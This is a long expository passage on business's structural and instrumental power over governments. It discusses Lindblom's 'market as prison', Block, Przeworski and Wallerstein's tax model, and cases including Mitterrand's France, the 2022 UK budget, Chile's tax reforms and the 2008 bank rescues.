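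This is how Lindblom explained the silence on grand issues such as redistribution. "They demand very little for themselves," he wrote of voters. He thought business opinions usually reached people indirectly, through news stories, films, speeches and conversation, and mostly confirmed what they had believed since childhood. People who hoped to join the upper class, or hoped their children would, also had good reason to adopt its opinions about private property and enterprise.

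Business tries to persuade the public. After Mobil ran an advertisement against his book, Lindblom asked *The New York Times* for space to reply, and the paper told him to buy an advertisement, which he couldn't afford. *More Than Academic Oligopoly in the Idea Market* (1981) describes foundations and research institutes that paid thousands of "neutral" academics and journalists, some of whom argued that government regulation of business was inefficient. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Political Principal/Agent Problem* urges business leaders to reinforce "the moral and intellectual legitimacy of markets".

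Showing that the persuasion works is much harder. Raj, Richter and Villarreal Diaz report that fewer than half of young Americans had a favourable view of capitalism, a poor result after decades of effort. Walzer and Skidelsky both noted in their reviews that Lindblom himself thought the old indoctrination was failing. He believed workers were demanding more from the economy than before, which they would hardly have done if business fully controlled what they wanted.

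People may also oppose redistribution for reasons of their own, such as distrust of government or the hope of becoming rich. To separate these reasons from business influence, researchers would have to compare similar people who had heard different amounts of business opinion. Lindblom had no such comparison, and circularity is the least well supported of his three claims. The claim about deference doesn't depend on circularity, and the two are partly in tension, because officials seldom have to choose between voters and business if voters already want what business wants.

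### Whether the corporation fits democracy

Charles Anderson (1978), in *The Political Economy of Charles E. Lindblom*, argued that Lindblom had conflated two logically distinct arguments. The first is that corporate power is a problem for liberal societies with market economies. The second is that the corporation fits "oddly" with democratic theory. Anderson thought political economists might learn more from the second.

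If Tesla's employees owned the company and elected its managers, the company would be much easier to fit into democratic theory, but Brandenburg's government would still want the factory and might still move the railway station. If instead the government could build car factories itself and didn't care whether Tesla came, Tesla would have no special power over the government, but its managers would still give orders to thousands of workers who had not elected them.

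Several critics of Lindblom and Dahl were really answering the argument about democratic theory. In the Partisan Review symposium, Wilson said that democracy is a means to other ends, and that an institution should have whatever internal arrangements help it do its job. He considered the complaint that corporations are insufficiently democratic one of the least helpful criticisms of big business. Vogel pointed out that no institution in society, not even the government, is governed by the people who work for it. They may both be right, but a government would still have to attract investment whether or not the country's firms were democratic.

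## The market as prison: how policies that unsettle investors are punished

*The Market as Prison*, which Lindblom published in *The Journal of Politics* in 1982, returns to governments' dependence on investment. *Politics and Markets* had explained why officials look after business. The 1982 article describes how the economy suffers when they don't, even though nobody has decided to harm it. Lindblom compared the market to a prison because he thought societies are usually punished for trying to reform it.

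### From a reform to a recession

Suppose a national government proposes a strict limit on factory smoke. The owner of a paper mill had planned to buy a second machine and hire eighty people. She works out that filters would take most of the extra profit, so she cancels the order. A brewery elsewhere puts off building a new bottling hall until the rules are clearer. The firm that would have made the paper machine lays off workers. By the next spring unemployment has risen. Voters have never heard of the mill's owner and couldn't vote her out, so they blame the government, which loses the election. The next environment minister finds a similar proposal in the files and decides not to pursue it.

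Lindblom called the loss of jobs, investment or growth that follows an unwelcome policy an automatic punishment. It is automatic because firms respond to the policy separately, without intending to punish anyone. A mill owner who cuts investment because a pollution rule raises her costs may even favour clean air, and she doesn't need to know what other firms are doing. A union that wanted to put the same pressure on the government would have to ballot its members and support them during a strike. Investors don't need to organise, so banning meetings between them would not remove the pressure. Firms do sometimes threaten governments deliberately, but Lindblom's argument doesn't depend on it.

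When officials expect a proposal to make firms cut investment, they drop it before any firm does so. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, gives the example of doubling the minimum wage overnight. Some voters would like this, but no party would do it, because parties would expect mass unemployment and money leaving the country. Farrelly adds that on Lindblom's account the market represses change without stopping it completely. A reform can still pass if it costs investors little or if the government combines it with tax relief.

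Lindblom thought this affected people's ideas as well as their policies. People who have seen many reforms fail stop proposing them, and eventually stop thinking about them. They treat the market as a fixed fact and only ask how policy can adapt to it. In 1977 he had blamed this mainly on business persuasion, but in the new account the experience of failed reforms is enough to cause it.

Blokland describes a narrowing of ideas that partly fits this account. He says that people argued vigorously about economic arrangements in the 1950s, that the argument faded in the 1980s, and that after the Eastern Bloc collapsed most people assumed the alternatives had failed. But investors could punish reforms in the 1950s too, so the market alone cannot explain the change. A defender of Lindblom could answer that the punishment was weaker then because most governments restricted the movement of money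 across their borders.

Lindblom did not want to abolish the market. Farrelly summarises him as arguing that democratic states had only ever arisen in societies with markets, but that such societies could not become fully democratic.

### Kalecki and Block on business confidence

The Polish economist Michał Kalecki had described a similar dependence in *Political Aspects of Full Employment* (1943). If a government leaves employment to private firms, he argued, the number of jobs depends on business confidence, and the government must avoid anything that might shake it. But governments had recently learned that they could create jobs themselves by borrowing and spending. A government that did this would have much less reason to worry about what investors thought.

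Kalecki therefore expected business leaders to oppose full employment, even though it would increase their sales. They would also lose authority over their workers because, as The Political Quarterly's *Rediscovering Kalecki* explains, the threat of dismissal means little to someone who can easily find another job. He expected business to favour more limited measures, such as help for private investment. In a reassessment with the same title as Kalecki's article, Sawyer (2023) says Kalecki expected business and finance to resist prolonged full employment in particular. They might accept government spending in a slump and then demand that it stop.

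Western Europe then had about twenty-five years of very low unemployment, which is hard to reconcile with Kalecki's prediction, although most governments did give up on full employment in the 1970s and 1980s. Kalecki also assumes more about business leaders than Lindblom does. Lindblom's argument works if the mill's owner considers only her own profits, whereas Kalecki's works only if business leaders give up some profit, and campaign, to protect the authority of employers in general.

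In *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (1977, reprinted in Jacobin in 2020), the American sociologist Fred Block argued that business owners know what is good for their own firms but usually not what keeps capitalism going. The people who run the state have to think about that because they depend on a healthy economy. A slump reduces their public support, as Lindblom also said, and it reduces what they can raise in taxes and loans. The second effect matters even to rulers who never face an election.

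Block defined business confidence as the sum of investors' separate judgements about whether a country is stable, its workers are under control, its taxes are likely to rise and its economy will grow. In his account, when a reforming left-wing government wins an election, currency traders expect inflation and immediately sell the country's money. The government can reassure them by dropping its programme. If it goes ahead, prices rise, the trade balance worsens and more money leaves. The government then controls prices, imports and foreign exchange. These controls frighten domestic firms, which stop investing. Unemployment rises, goods run short, and the government loses power in parliament or in a military coup. Block admitted that conspirators often take part in such events, but considered them "basically superfluous".

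One of his models was Chile, where the army overthrew the socialist president Salvador Allende in 1973. The United States government had also been trying to damage Chile's economy, so it is unclear from this case whether investors alone would have been enough.

John Bellamy Foster, a Marxist writer, considers Block's view extreme because Block denies that capitalists have the class consciousness they would need to turn economic power into political rule. Foster may be right that they have it, but Block's mechanism would still work, because an owner who expects a loss will put off investing whether or not she belongs to a well-organised class.

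Block thought investors lose their veto during major wars, deep depressions and postwar reconstruction. In wartime the government controls the movement of money and buys much of what factories produce. In a depression investment has already collapsed, so firms have little left to withhold. In an epilogue to the Jacobin reprint, he explains that in 1933 the Depression let Franklin Roosevelt take the dollar off the gold standard and choose his neighbour Henry Morgenthau to run the Treasury, instead of a financier who would reassure investors. Block thinks investors would normally have moved their money abroad, but in 1933 they could find nowhere safer. He hoped the pandemic would create a similar opening. Congress passed very large spending laws in 2021 and 2022, but not the radical tax reform he wanted.

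### A tax that leaves investment alone

Lindblom and Block both thought that policies that take money from owners usually reduce investment. Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, used a formal model to examine whether this is always so. In the model, private owners divide their profit between investment and consumption to maximize their consumption over time. The government can tax owners and transfer money to wage earners but, as in Lindblom's argument, cannot order owners to invest. The theory of structural dependence holds that every government in this position has to protect the owners' share.

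The first of the model's two results is static, meaning that it describes an economy in which the policies are already in force. In that economy, the theory is false. A government can use taxes and transfers to choose almost any division of consumption between owners and wage earners, and owners will go on investing, as long as the tax falls on the profits they take out and spend and exempts the profits they invest.

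For example, a machine might cost 100 and yield 10 a year, a return of 10 per cent. The government taxes profits at 40 per cent but lets the owner deduct the full cost of the machine immediately. She deducts 100 from her other taxable profits and saves 40 in tax, so the machine costs her 60. The tax then takes 4 of the 10 she earns each year and leaves her 6, which is still a return of 10 per cent on her 60. In effect, the government has paid 40 per cent of the price in return for 40 per cent of the yield.

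The second, dynamic result concerns the period when investors expect a policy that has not yet begun. Suppose the government announces the same tax for a future date. An owner who buys the machine now pays the full 100, because she has no tax yet to deduct it from. Once the tax begins, she will keep only 6 a year, a return of 6 per cent.

| Situation | Net cost | Net yearly yield | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
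| No tax | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Tax in force, with full deduction | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Tax announced for later, machine bought now | 100 | 6 | 6% |

If the tax is some years away, she earns slightly more than 6 per cent, because she keeps the whole 10 until it takes effect. But she can earn 10 per cent by waiting, so she and other owners wait. Investment falls even though the tax would do no damage once in force. Przeworski and Wallerstein conclude that the state may depend on capital in this dynamic sense.

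In March 2021 the British finance minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that the tax on company profits would rise from 19 to 25 per cent two years later. This gave firms a reason to delay buying machinery, since they could then deduct the cost at the higher rate. Sunak therefore let firms deduct 130 per cent of the cost in the meantime. At a tax rate of 19 per cent, this saved them 24.7 pence for every pound they spent, almost as much as they would save by deducting the full cost at 25 per cent. A government can sometimes cancel the effect of anticipation in this way, but it gives up tax revenue to do so.

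A government can also bring in a tax on the day it is announced. This is harder for a party that campaigned on the tax, because investors will have known about it for months before the party can pass a law, and parliamentary debate gives them more time. The more openly a democracy decides on a reform, the longer investors have to hold back investment, and if the economy slumps before the next election, the reform may never begin.

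The static result also has limits. A new firm with no other profits gets nothing from the deduction unless the government pays it the 40 in cash. The result is weaker, too, for investors who can go abroad. Suppose a company can build one very profitable factory, which costs 100 and yields 20 a year wherever it stands. In a country with no profit tax, the company keeps all 20. In the country with the 40 per cent tax, the deduction reduces the factory's cost to 60 and the company keeps 12 a year. It can invest the remaining 40 elsewhere at 10 per cent and earn another 4, but that brings the total to only 16, so it builds the factory abroad. The same calculation for the ordinary machine gives 10 in both places. The deduction therefore protects ordinary investment but not the exceptional, movable projects that governments compete for hardest, such as Tesla's factory.

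### How much taxes respond

If governments depend on investment, we would expect them to cut taxes when investment is low. Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, tested this in 16 affluent democracies between 1965 and 1984. He found that low business investment was associated with lower tax burdens on companies, especially in economic crises. In hard times, low investment was also associated with cuts in personal income tax. But the response was relatively small and varied with politics. Swank concluded that governments have choices. Some may have lowered company taxes as part of a wider set of policies that both maintained investment and served their own supporters.

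These findings count against the idea that investors dictate tax policy, but less so against the idea that officials anticipate investors' reactions. If a government keeps company taxes low for fear of losing investment, investment may never fall, and Swank would have no response to measure. Many of his 16 countries also restricted the movement of money abroad for much of the period, so investors may have gained influence since.

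### France, 1981 to 1983

Four years after Block described what happens to reforming governments, French voters elected François Mitterrand, the first Socialist president of the Fifth Republic. His government raised the minimum wage and family benefits, gave workers a fifth week of paid holiday, lowered the retirement age to 60 and taxed large fortunes. It also nationalised most of the banks and several of the largest industrial companies.

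Much of what followed resembled Block's scenario. Investors sold francs, and the government tightened its controls on taking money out of the country. It devalued the franc in October 1981 and again in June 1982, when it also froze prices and wages. Some of Mitterrand's advisers wanted to leave the European Monetary System, which limited exchange-rate movements between member countries' currencies, and protect French industry from imports. In March 1983 he decided to stay in, devalued a third time, cut spending and raised taxes. The Socialists lost their parliamentary majority in 1986, though Mitterrand himself won again in 1988.

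Nationalisation did not free the government from this pressure. The government could now tell the managers of large banks and manufacturers to invest, but it still depended on people who held francs and could sell them. Lindblom had concentrated on firms that cut investment or jobs, whereas in France a currency crisis changed the government's policy. French business investment was weak in these years, but it had also been weak before the election.

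It is less clear that investors were punishing socialism. French prices were rising more than twice as fast as German ones, which would have weakened the franc under any government. When French people had more money to spend, they bought more imports, while recessions in other rich countries made it harder for French exporters to find customers. Jacques Chirac's conservative government had stimulated the economy in September 1975, and six months later the franc had to leave an earlier European currency arrangement. Mitterrand's government might have avoided some of its trouble by devaluing heavily as soon as it took office.

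### The British budget of September 2022

Investors can also punish policies that would raise profits, as they did after Kwasi Kwarteng, the finance minister in Liz Truss's new government, presented his budget on 23 September 2022. He cancelled the rise in company tax that Sunak had announced, abolished the top rate of income tax, and cut other taxes, at a cost of about £45 billion a year. He planned to borrow the money, on top of tens of billions of pounds for subsidies on energy bills, and he published no independent forecast of the effect on the public finances.

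Three days later the pound fell to its lowest level ever against the dollar. Lenders demanded much higher interest on British government bonds, and mortgage rates rose. Many pension funds had borrowed to buy more of these bonds. As bond prices fell, the funds had to find cash quickly, so they sold bonds, which pushed prices down further. On 28 September the Bank of England began buying bonds to stop the fall in prices. Truss dismissed Kwarteng on 14 October, and his successor reversed nearly all the tax cuts. Truss announced her resignation on 20 October, about six weeks after taking office. The tax on company profits rose to 25 per cent the following April.

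The punishment was automatic in most respects. Thousands of lenders and fund managers acted separately, and few of them can have wanted to bring down a government that was cutting their taxes. But Lindblom's chain of events begins with a fall in expected profits, and this policy raised them. Block's account fits better because it includes the state's need to borrow and the decisions of currency traders. Lenders' interests also differ from those of other businesses, and in this case pressure from lenders led to a higher tax on profits.

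### Punishment or information

"Punishment" suggests that the policy was good. Someone who approved of Mitterrand's reforms will probably say that investors punished them, but that investors simply recognised Truss's 2022 budget as a bad one. An admirer of Truss may say the opposite. Farrelly avoids the problem by treating the punishment as one of the drawbacks of a reform. He thinks a just society will push a reform through if its likely benefits outweigh the likely punishments, and abandon it otherwise, though he admits that it is hard to compare, for example, a cleaner environment with damage to the economy.

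Some of these costs help show whether a policy is a good idea. Filters for the paper mill use steel and labour that could have gone into something else, and a publicly owned mill would have to pay for them too, so a minister would be wrong to ignore that cost. In Przeworski and Wallerstein's dynamic result, by contrast, the machine produces 10 a year before the tax, after the tax and while everybody waits for it. The fall in investment during the wait therefore doesn't show whether the tax is a bad idea, and it ends when the tax begins.

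Investors can also be right about the economy but wrong about the policy. If the brewery expects a recession and stops building, it helps to cause one. Investors' judgements also leave out most of what a policy is meant to achieve. The mill's owner can estimate how the filters will affect her profits, but her accounts don't record cases of bronchitis. Block pointed out that business confidence rises when a government restores order, "no matter how brutal" its methods, and gave the example of Louis Bonaparte's coup in France in 1851.

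The British case involved both kinds of loss. Lenders had reason to ask for more interest from a government that planned to borrow heavily and published no forecast. The pension funds sold because they needed the cash, whatever they thought of the budget. In France, the people who sold francs were right to expect a devaluation, but their sales were a poor guide to whether a fifth week of holiday, which French workers still have, was worth its cost.

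## Structural and instrumental power: how to tell them apart

Structural power is influence that comes from others' dependence on a firm's economic decisions, whether or not the firm lobbies. The people who sold francs in 1983, for example, changed French policy without asking the government for anything. Instrumental power is influence exerted through deliberate political action, such as lobbying, donations, campaigns and personal access. A government that wants to limit business influence has to know which kind it faces, because lobbying rules limit only instrumental power.

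### What counts as each kind

The political scientist Tasha Fairfield (2010), in *The Politics of Revenue-Raising Tax Reform in Latin America*, argues that a firm's ability to leave gives it structural power only if the policy also gives it a reason to cut or move its investment and officials believe it will do so. A mine that stays very profitable after a tax rise has no reason to close, whatever its owners say. Officials can also misjudge the danger, and drop a harmless reform or go ahead with a damaging one. Scholars disagree about how automatic this process is.

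Fairfield divides the sources of instrumental power into relationships and resources. Relationships can include friendships with cabinet members, former executives in government posts, regular meetings with ministers, and ties to a political party that depends on business support. Resources include money, technical expertise, access to the media, and the ability to act together with other firms.

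Firms can also stop investing or selling as a political protest, which Fairfield treats as instrumental power. In 2008 Argentina raised its taxes on farm exports, and farmers refused to sell their produce. Each of them could still have made money by selling, so they had to organise and sustain the refusal. The government withdrew the increase. If farmers had instead planted less because the tax made grain unprofitable, they would not have needed to organise, and their power would have been structural.

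### Two tests

One test for structural power is whether the official would have acted the same way if the firm had said nothing. Suppose an environment minister drops a smoke limit because her own economists expect the limit to make a paper mill cancel its new machine. The mill's owner has never written to her, met her or given money to her party, so lobbying cannot explain the decision.

A firm's power is instrumental if its lobbying would have worked even had it employed no one and invested nothing. The National Rifle Association's power is clearly instrumental by this test, because American legislators worry about how its members will vote and hardly at all about how many people it employs. A company's power is also instrumental when a minister gives it a licence because its chairman paid for her campaign.

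Silence from business does not prove that its power is structural, because officials anticipate lobbying as well as lost investment. A finance minister may abandon a tax because he expects the employers' association to defeat it in parliament, so the association wins without having to lobby. To tell the two kinds of power apart, one has to ask what the official feared. The power was structural if he feared a slump and instrumental if he feared losing the vote.

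Either test can also indicate power where there was only agreement. A minister who thinks the smoke limit is a bad idea would drop it even if the mill had closed years ago.

### The lobbyist who warns of lost jobs

Many real cases combine the two kinds of power. Suppose a lobbyist for the mill tells the minister that the limit will eliminate eighty jobs. She had not thought about jobs and would have acted differently if he had said nothing, so his lobbying was instrumental power. But his warning was credible only because the mill employed people, which gave it structural power.

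How much the lobbying added depends on what she already knew and whether the warning was true. If her economists had told her the same thing a month earlier, it added little. If the warning was true but new to her, the lobbyist made her aware of a dependence that already existed. If the mill would have gone ahead with its machine anyway, he was bluffing, and it worked because she trusted him or had nobody to check his figures. Fairfield (2016), in *Structural Power in Latin America*, notes that business regularly says tax rises will hurt investment, and that officials don't always believe it. Officials are more likely to believe it if the firms have technical expertise, good media access or close relationships with them.

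Chile's 2014 tax reform was a mixed case of structural and instrumental power on a national scale. The richest 1 per cent of Chileans received at least 22 per cent of national income and paid an average tax rate of about 15 per cent. After large student protests, President Michelle Bachelet proposed to tax them more and spend the money on education. Business leaders predicted less investment and more unemployment, and the government gave way on central parts of the bill. A student leader complained that if investment fell, it would be because the people predicting it had stopped investing.

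Fairfield attributes the concessions largely to structural power, though she adds that nobody was demonstrating for the reform by then. It is hard to know what the government would have conceded if business had kept quiet.

### Evidence of things that didn't happen

Bachelet's government published a bill, so researchers could compare it with the law that passed. But structural power is hardest to detect when it is most effective, because a minister who expects to lose investment may never draft a bill. This again raises Polsby's question of how anyone can study decisions that nobody made. Researchers have tried to answer it by comparing similar places, following one country through a change in its institutions, and asking officials what they decided not to propose.

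Matthew Crenson compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Both had very dirty air, but East Chicago passed a law to control it in 1949 and Gary waited until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies, while Gary had been founded by U.S. Steel, which still dominated its economy. Crenson found that U.S. Steel took almost no part in the argument over pollution. Its executives told campaigners that dirty air was terrible and then did nothing, which left the campaigners without an opponent. He concluded that Gary's leaders held back because they expected the company to object. Using interviews from 51 American cities, he also found that air pollution was less likely to become a public issue where industry had a reputation for power.

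U.S. Steel said so little that lobbying is a poor explanation for Gary's delay. But a reputation for power could mean that the city's leaders expected to lose either jobs or a political fight. Gary also had a strong party organisation, which East Chicago lacked. Party bosses who won votes by handing out jobs and favours had little to gain from cleaner air for everybody.

East Chicago also depended on steel, so if dependence on an industry were enough to silence officials, the city should have hesitated as long as Gary did. Perhaps a city is more cautious when one firm could ruin it, but a comparison of two cities cannot establish that.

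### From the states to Washington

Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, studied the United States before, during and after the Great Depression. They argue that structural power varies, above all with how easily firms can move. A manufacturer could leave Ohio for Indiana much more easily than leave the country. Business should therefore have had more structural power while the states made social policy than after the federal government took over.

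The laws that states passed before 1929 fit this argument. Most industrial states adopted compensation for injured workers soon after 1910, and employers wanted it because injury lawsuits were expensive and unpredictable. In a survey by the National Association of Manufacturers, 95 per cent of employers favoured it. No state introduced public insurance against unemployment, illness or old age. Six states had pension laws, but these let each county decide whether to take part, and only about 1,000 people nationwide received a pension. Fifteen states passed minimum wages for women, mostly states with little industry. Massachusetts was the only one in the industrial Midwest and Northeast, and it relied on publicity to enforce the law.

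Hacker and Pierson also checked whether the states simply disliked spending money. Between 1902 and 1927, state and local spending on schools and roads, which helped business, rose from $475 million to $4.3 billion, while welfare's share of their budgets fell from 3.3 to 1.9 per cent. Reformers also drafted model laws and tried to negotiate agreements between states, which they would have had less reason to do if states had not feared losing firms to their neighbours.

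In 1935 Congress passed the Social Security Act, which set up national old-age insurance and led every state to adopt unemployment insurance. Firms could no longer escape the cost by moving to another state. An executive who had advised on the plans thought only about 5 per cent of employers wanted anything like the Act.

The timing supports Hacker and Pierson, but the Depression changed several other things at once. Firms had less investment to withhold, as Block said of depressions in general. The Republicans, the main allies of business in Congress, had lost heavily, and unions were growing. Hacker and Pierson acknowledge that business also lost instrumental power, so it is hard to say how much the move to Washington mattered by itself.

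Hacker and Pierson's evidence from the states has a similar weakness. Employers campaigned against many of the bills that failed, and legislators might have passed some of them without that opposition. Hacker and Pierson concede that indirect influence is hard to prove conclusively. Their best evidence is the pattern across different kinds of policy, since a general dislike of government would not explain why states built so many roads.

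They also warn against inferring what business wanted from what it later accepted, since an employer may support a law because he has given up hope of repealing it. Some historians, for example, have concluded that business was behind Social Security all along because many employers came to terms with it after 1935.

### Taxes that ministers never proposed

Fairfield examined 82 tax proposals in Chile, Argentina and Bolivia, and interviewed 322 people, including two former presidents and nearly every finance minister of the period. She asked the ministers and their staff which taxes they had wanted but decided not to propose, and why. She then checked their answers against one another and against official records and newspapers.

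Chile and Argentina both needed more revenue in the 1990s and 2000s. Argentina gradually raised its tax on company profits from 20 to 35 per cent, the highest rate in the region, while Chile's was still 17 per cent in 2009. Fairfield points out in *Private Wealth and Public Revenue in Latin America* that one would not expect this difference if capital mobility determined tax rates, because capital could easily leave Argentina too.

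She found that business had little structural power over company tax in either country. Chilean governments held back from raising it because of business's instrumental power. Business was united and had close ties to right-wing parties that could block a bill in the Senate. Ministers also consulted it regularly on economic policy and did not want to spoil the relationship. Argentine business was divided and had much weaker ties to legislators. Chile therefore shows why silence from business is poor evidence of structural power. Governments there kept large tax increases off the agenda without waiting for business to object, but they mainly feared a political fight.

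Fairfield found more structural power in Argentine banking. During the 1990s, both kinds of power kept the tax agency from getting full access to bank records. The financial crisis of 2001 weakened both, and the agency then got full access, according to *Business power and tax reform* (2010), Fairfield's article comparing the two countries. Interest on bank deposits remained exempt from income tax even after the crisis, which she attributes partly to continuing fears about investment and partly to the smaller amount of money the tax would have raised.

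These findings depend on what officials remembered and were willing to admit. Fairfield thought they had little reason to mislead a foreign academic, but many had trouble recalling the details of reforms from the early 1990s. A former minister may also find it more dignified to say he was protecting investment than to admit he was afraid of a senator. Interviews are no help with reforms that never occurred to anyone, which were the ones that worried Lindblom most.

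### Counting wins and losses

Other researchers have counted who wins when groups openly disagree. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed a random sample of 98 Washington lobbying issues for up to four years and found that resources hardly affected outcomes. On most of the issues policy did not change at all, and rich and poor groups were often on the same side.

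For *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 questions about proposed policy changes from national opinion polls between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. The preferences of people with high incomes and the positions of interest groups, especially business groups, both helped to predict the outcome. After accounting for these, Gilens and Page found that the preferences of average citizens made almost no difference.

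Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans mostly wanted the same things. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about nine in ten of these proposals. On the rest, the rich got their way only 53 per cent of the time. Gilens and Page answered that counting majorities does not measure how far apart the groups were.

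Whoever is right, these studies cannot settle how much structural power business has. Lobbyists were already working on every issue in Baumgartner's sample, and pollsters had asked about every proposal in Gilens and Page's. A reform that a minister dropped before anyone heard of it is unlikely to appear in either sample. In *Goodbye to Pluralism?*, Pierson argues that open contests will usually look fairly even, because groups that expect to lose badly seldom start them.

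A count of wins also leaves out how much a group gave up before the contest began. Residents might want the smoke cut by 80% but ask for only 20% because they think the council will accept no more. If the council agrees, the researcher records a win for the residents.

Neither study measured officials' dependence on investment. Baumgartner and colleagues measured resources such as money and staff, which are sources of instrumental power. A car maker and a professional association with equal lobbying budgets would look alike in these data, although only the car maker can lay off thousands of workers. Gilens and Page compared preferences with outcomes, which doesn't show whether a tax that business groups opposed failed because of lobbying, because officials feared losing investment, or because officials thought it was a bad tax.

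A defender of Lindblom could also misuse Pierson's argument by dismissing every defeat for business as minor and insisting that the important issues never came up. To be convincing, the defender needs evidence of which proposals officials dropped and why.

### A checklist for a single episode

These questions apply to one decision at a time, whether it concerns a city's smoke or a national AI safety bill.

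1. What did the firm want before it knew what it could get? Early statements and internal papers are better evidence than its later support for a law it could not stop.
2. Which options did officials drop, and when? Drafts, memos and interviews may reveal proposals that never became public.
3. Did the policy give firms a reason to cut or move investment, and could they have done so? Governments can sometimes make leaving pointless. Farrell and Newman (2016), in *Behind Structural Power Lies Structuring Power*, give the example of European privacy rules, which reach firms that move overseas.
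4. Did officials fear a loss of investment before anyone warned them about it? If that fear would have produced the same decision without a word from the firm, its power was structural.
5. Would the firm's lobbying, or the lobbying that officials expected, have worked had the firm employed no one and invested nothing? If so, its power was instrumental. If the lobbying worked only because it drew attention to jobs or investment, the case is mixed.
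6. Would officials have made the same decision if no firm had stood to lose anything? If so, they probably just agreed with business. A similar proposal that put less investment at risk is the best check.

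## Is structural power automatic? The objection from business defeats

Business sometimes loses even when a law would cost it a great deal, which should be rare if officials always depend on investment. In December 1970 President Nixon signed a Clean Air Act that required car makers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust fumes by about 90 per cent by the mid-1970s. The companies said they didn't have the technology. They were among the country's largest employers, yet the Senate had passed its version of the bill by 73 votes to none.

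### American business in the 1970s

Defeats like this were central to David Vogel's case against Lindblom. In *The Power of Business in America*, Vogel (1983) pointed out that Congress passed as many consumer protection laws between 1965 and 1970 as in the previous seventy-five years, and that business had initiated only a handful of them. He also quoted a 1977 report by the Conference Board, a business research group, which described a drastic drop in the influence of even the oil industry, which had once been "riding high in Washington".

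Companies then organised, hiring more staff to deal with government and forming coalitions to fight individual bills. More than a hundred organisations worked together to defeat a bill that would have let building unions picket a whole site over a dispute with one employer. In 1978 Congress cut the tax on capital gains.

A theory of permanent privilege has trouble explaining both the fall and the recovery. Pluralists have less trouble because they expect business power to vary with public opinion, the economy, the skill of particular firms and the strength of other groups, as Vogel (1987) explains in *The new political science of corporate power*. He argued in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) that business loses influence when people take prosperity for granted and regains it when they worry about growth. Lindblom could have predicted the same pattern, since officials have more reason to fear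 losing investment when jobs are scarce.

The timing doesn't fit either of them perfectly. Vogel thought business influence was probably at its lowest during the recession of 1974–75, when officials should have been most anxious about jobs. The recession followed the Arab oil embargo and Nixon's resignation, and many Americans suspected the oil companies of profiting from the shortage. Officials may not defer more to business in a slump if voters blame business for it.

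Firms also disagreed with one another. In 1977 the Business Roundtable, which represents the heads of very large companies, split over whether to fight a bill that would have made it easier for unions to recruit. General Electric and DuPont voted with the minority. Pollution law also divided firms, since the exhaust standards hurt car makers but created a market for catalytic converters. An official who knows that a law can hurt one industry and help another has less reason to fear that total investment will fall.

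Vogel's 1987 article *Political Science and the Study of Corporate Power* adds that Lindblom exaggerated how much the economy depends on investment decisions and underestimated politicians' ability to influence them. It cites a report in *The Economist* that companies with twenty or fewer employees created two-thirds of new American jobs between 1968 and 1976. This weakens a large company's threat to leave, but not Lindblom's argument about automatic punishment, because thousands of small employers can also respond to a tax. Many of the tools politicians use to influence investment, such as tax credits, are the inducements that Lindblom said they would have to offer.

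The defeats were also less complete than they looked. As Vogel noted, the car industry repeatedly got the government to postpone its emissions deadlines. Judging the car makers' influence therefore requires counting both the 1970 vote, which they lost, and the postponements they later won.

### When business was united

If disagreement between firms explains these defeats, business should do better when it is united. In *American Business and Political Power*, Smith (2000) tested this on American lawmaking since the Second World War, using the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's positions to identify issues on which business agreed. He found that a united business community lost in Congress unless the public supported it. Firms tend to unite over issues such as tax rates, air pollution and product liability, which also get the most media attention. Voters therefore hear about these issues, and legislators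 have to consider what voters think.

Smith's finding is harder for Lindblom to answer than a list of defeats because it concerns the issues that affect the most firms at once, where a government should most fear a general fall in investment. But Smith, like Baumgartner and colleagues, could not count proposals that officials had already dropped.

Gilens and Page seem to contradict Smith, since they found that average citizens had almost no influence over policy. *The Universe of Organized Interests*, a textbook chapter, quotes their phrase "democracy by coincidence" for a system in which ordinary citizens get what they want when elites want it too. Smith describes nearly the reverse, with business getting its way when the public happens to agree. The studies used different samples, and their results may partly reflect how often business and the public want the same thing.

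Smith also found that companies gain the most influence when they work with think tanks and similar organisations to shape what Americans believe government should do. This supports Lindblom's claim that business may partly shape what voters want, but it also implies that business influence depends on persuasion, which can fail.

### The bank rescues of 2008

After the financial crisis, several political scientists returned to structural power but rejected the idea that it works automatically. They argued that some firms have much more of it than others, and that it works only when they use it. *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States* (Culpepper and Reinke, 2014) compared how the two governments rescued their banks.

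On 13 October 2008 Henry Paulson, the American Treasury secretary, called the heads of nine large banks to a meeting and told them to accept a combined $125 billion of public money. He wanted strong banks to take it too, so that accepting it wouldn't mark a bank as failing. In return the government would get dividends and the right to buy shares later, which would be valuable if the banks recovered. Richard Kovacevich, the chairman of Wells Fargo, objected that his bank didn't need the money. Paulson warned him that the regulators, who were in the room, could declare the bank short of capital. All nine banks signed the agreement to take the money.

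The British government also wanted an industry-wide rescue, but HSBC refused state money. HSBC earned most of its profits outside Britain, especially in Asia, so British officials had little to threaten it with. Without HSBC, the strongest bank, the government put its money into the weakest ones and later sold its shares in one of them, Royal Bank of Scotland, at a heavy loss.

Culpepper and Reinke conclude that the American rescue showed the big banks' vulnerability, because their future income depended on the American market and they could not defy its regulators. Many people instead cite the rescue as proof that the banks controlled Washington. Culpepper and Reinke's best evidence is the comparison between Wells Fargo and HSBC. Both banks said they could manage without public money, but only HSBC was able to refuse it. One refusal is limited support for a theory, however, and Barclays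 also avoided taking state capital by raising billions of pounds from investors in the Gulf. A bank's other sources of money may therefore matter as much as where it earns its profits.

Woll (2016) offers a different explanation in *Politics in the Interest of Capital*. She compares the negotiations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves first loses. If banks seem too disorganised to rescue one another, the government has to swerve and pay for the rescue itself. Danish banks already had an association for dealing with failing lenders, and in 2008 they agreed to bear up to 35 billion kroner of the losses under a state guarantee. Irish banks had no comparable arrangement, and Ireland's rescue eventually cost the state about €64 billion.

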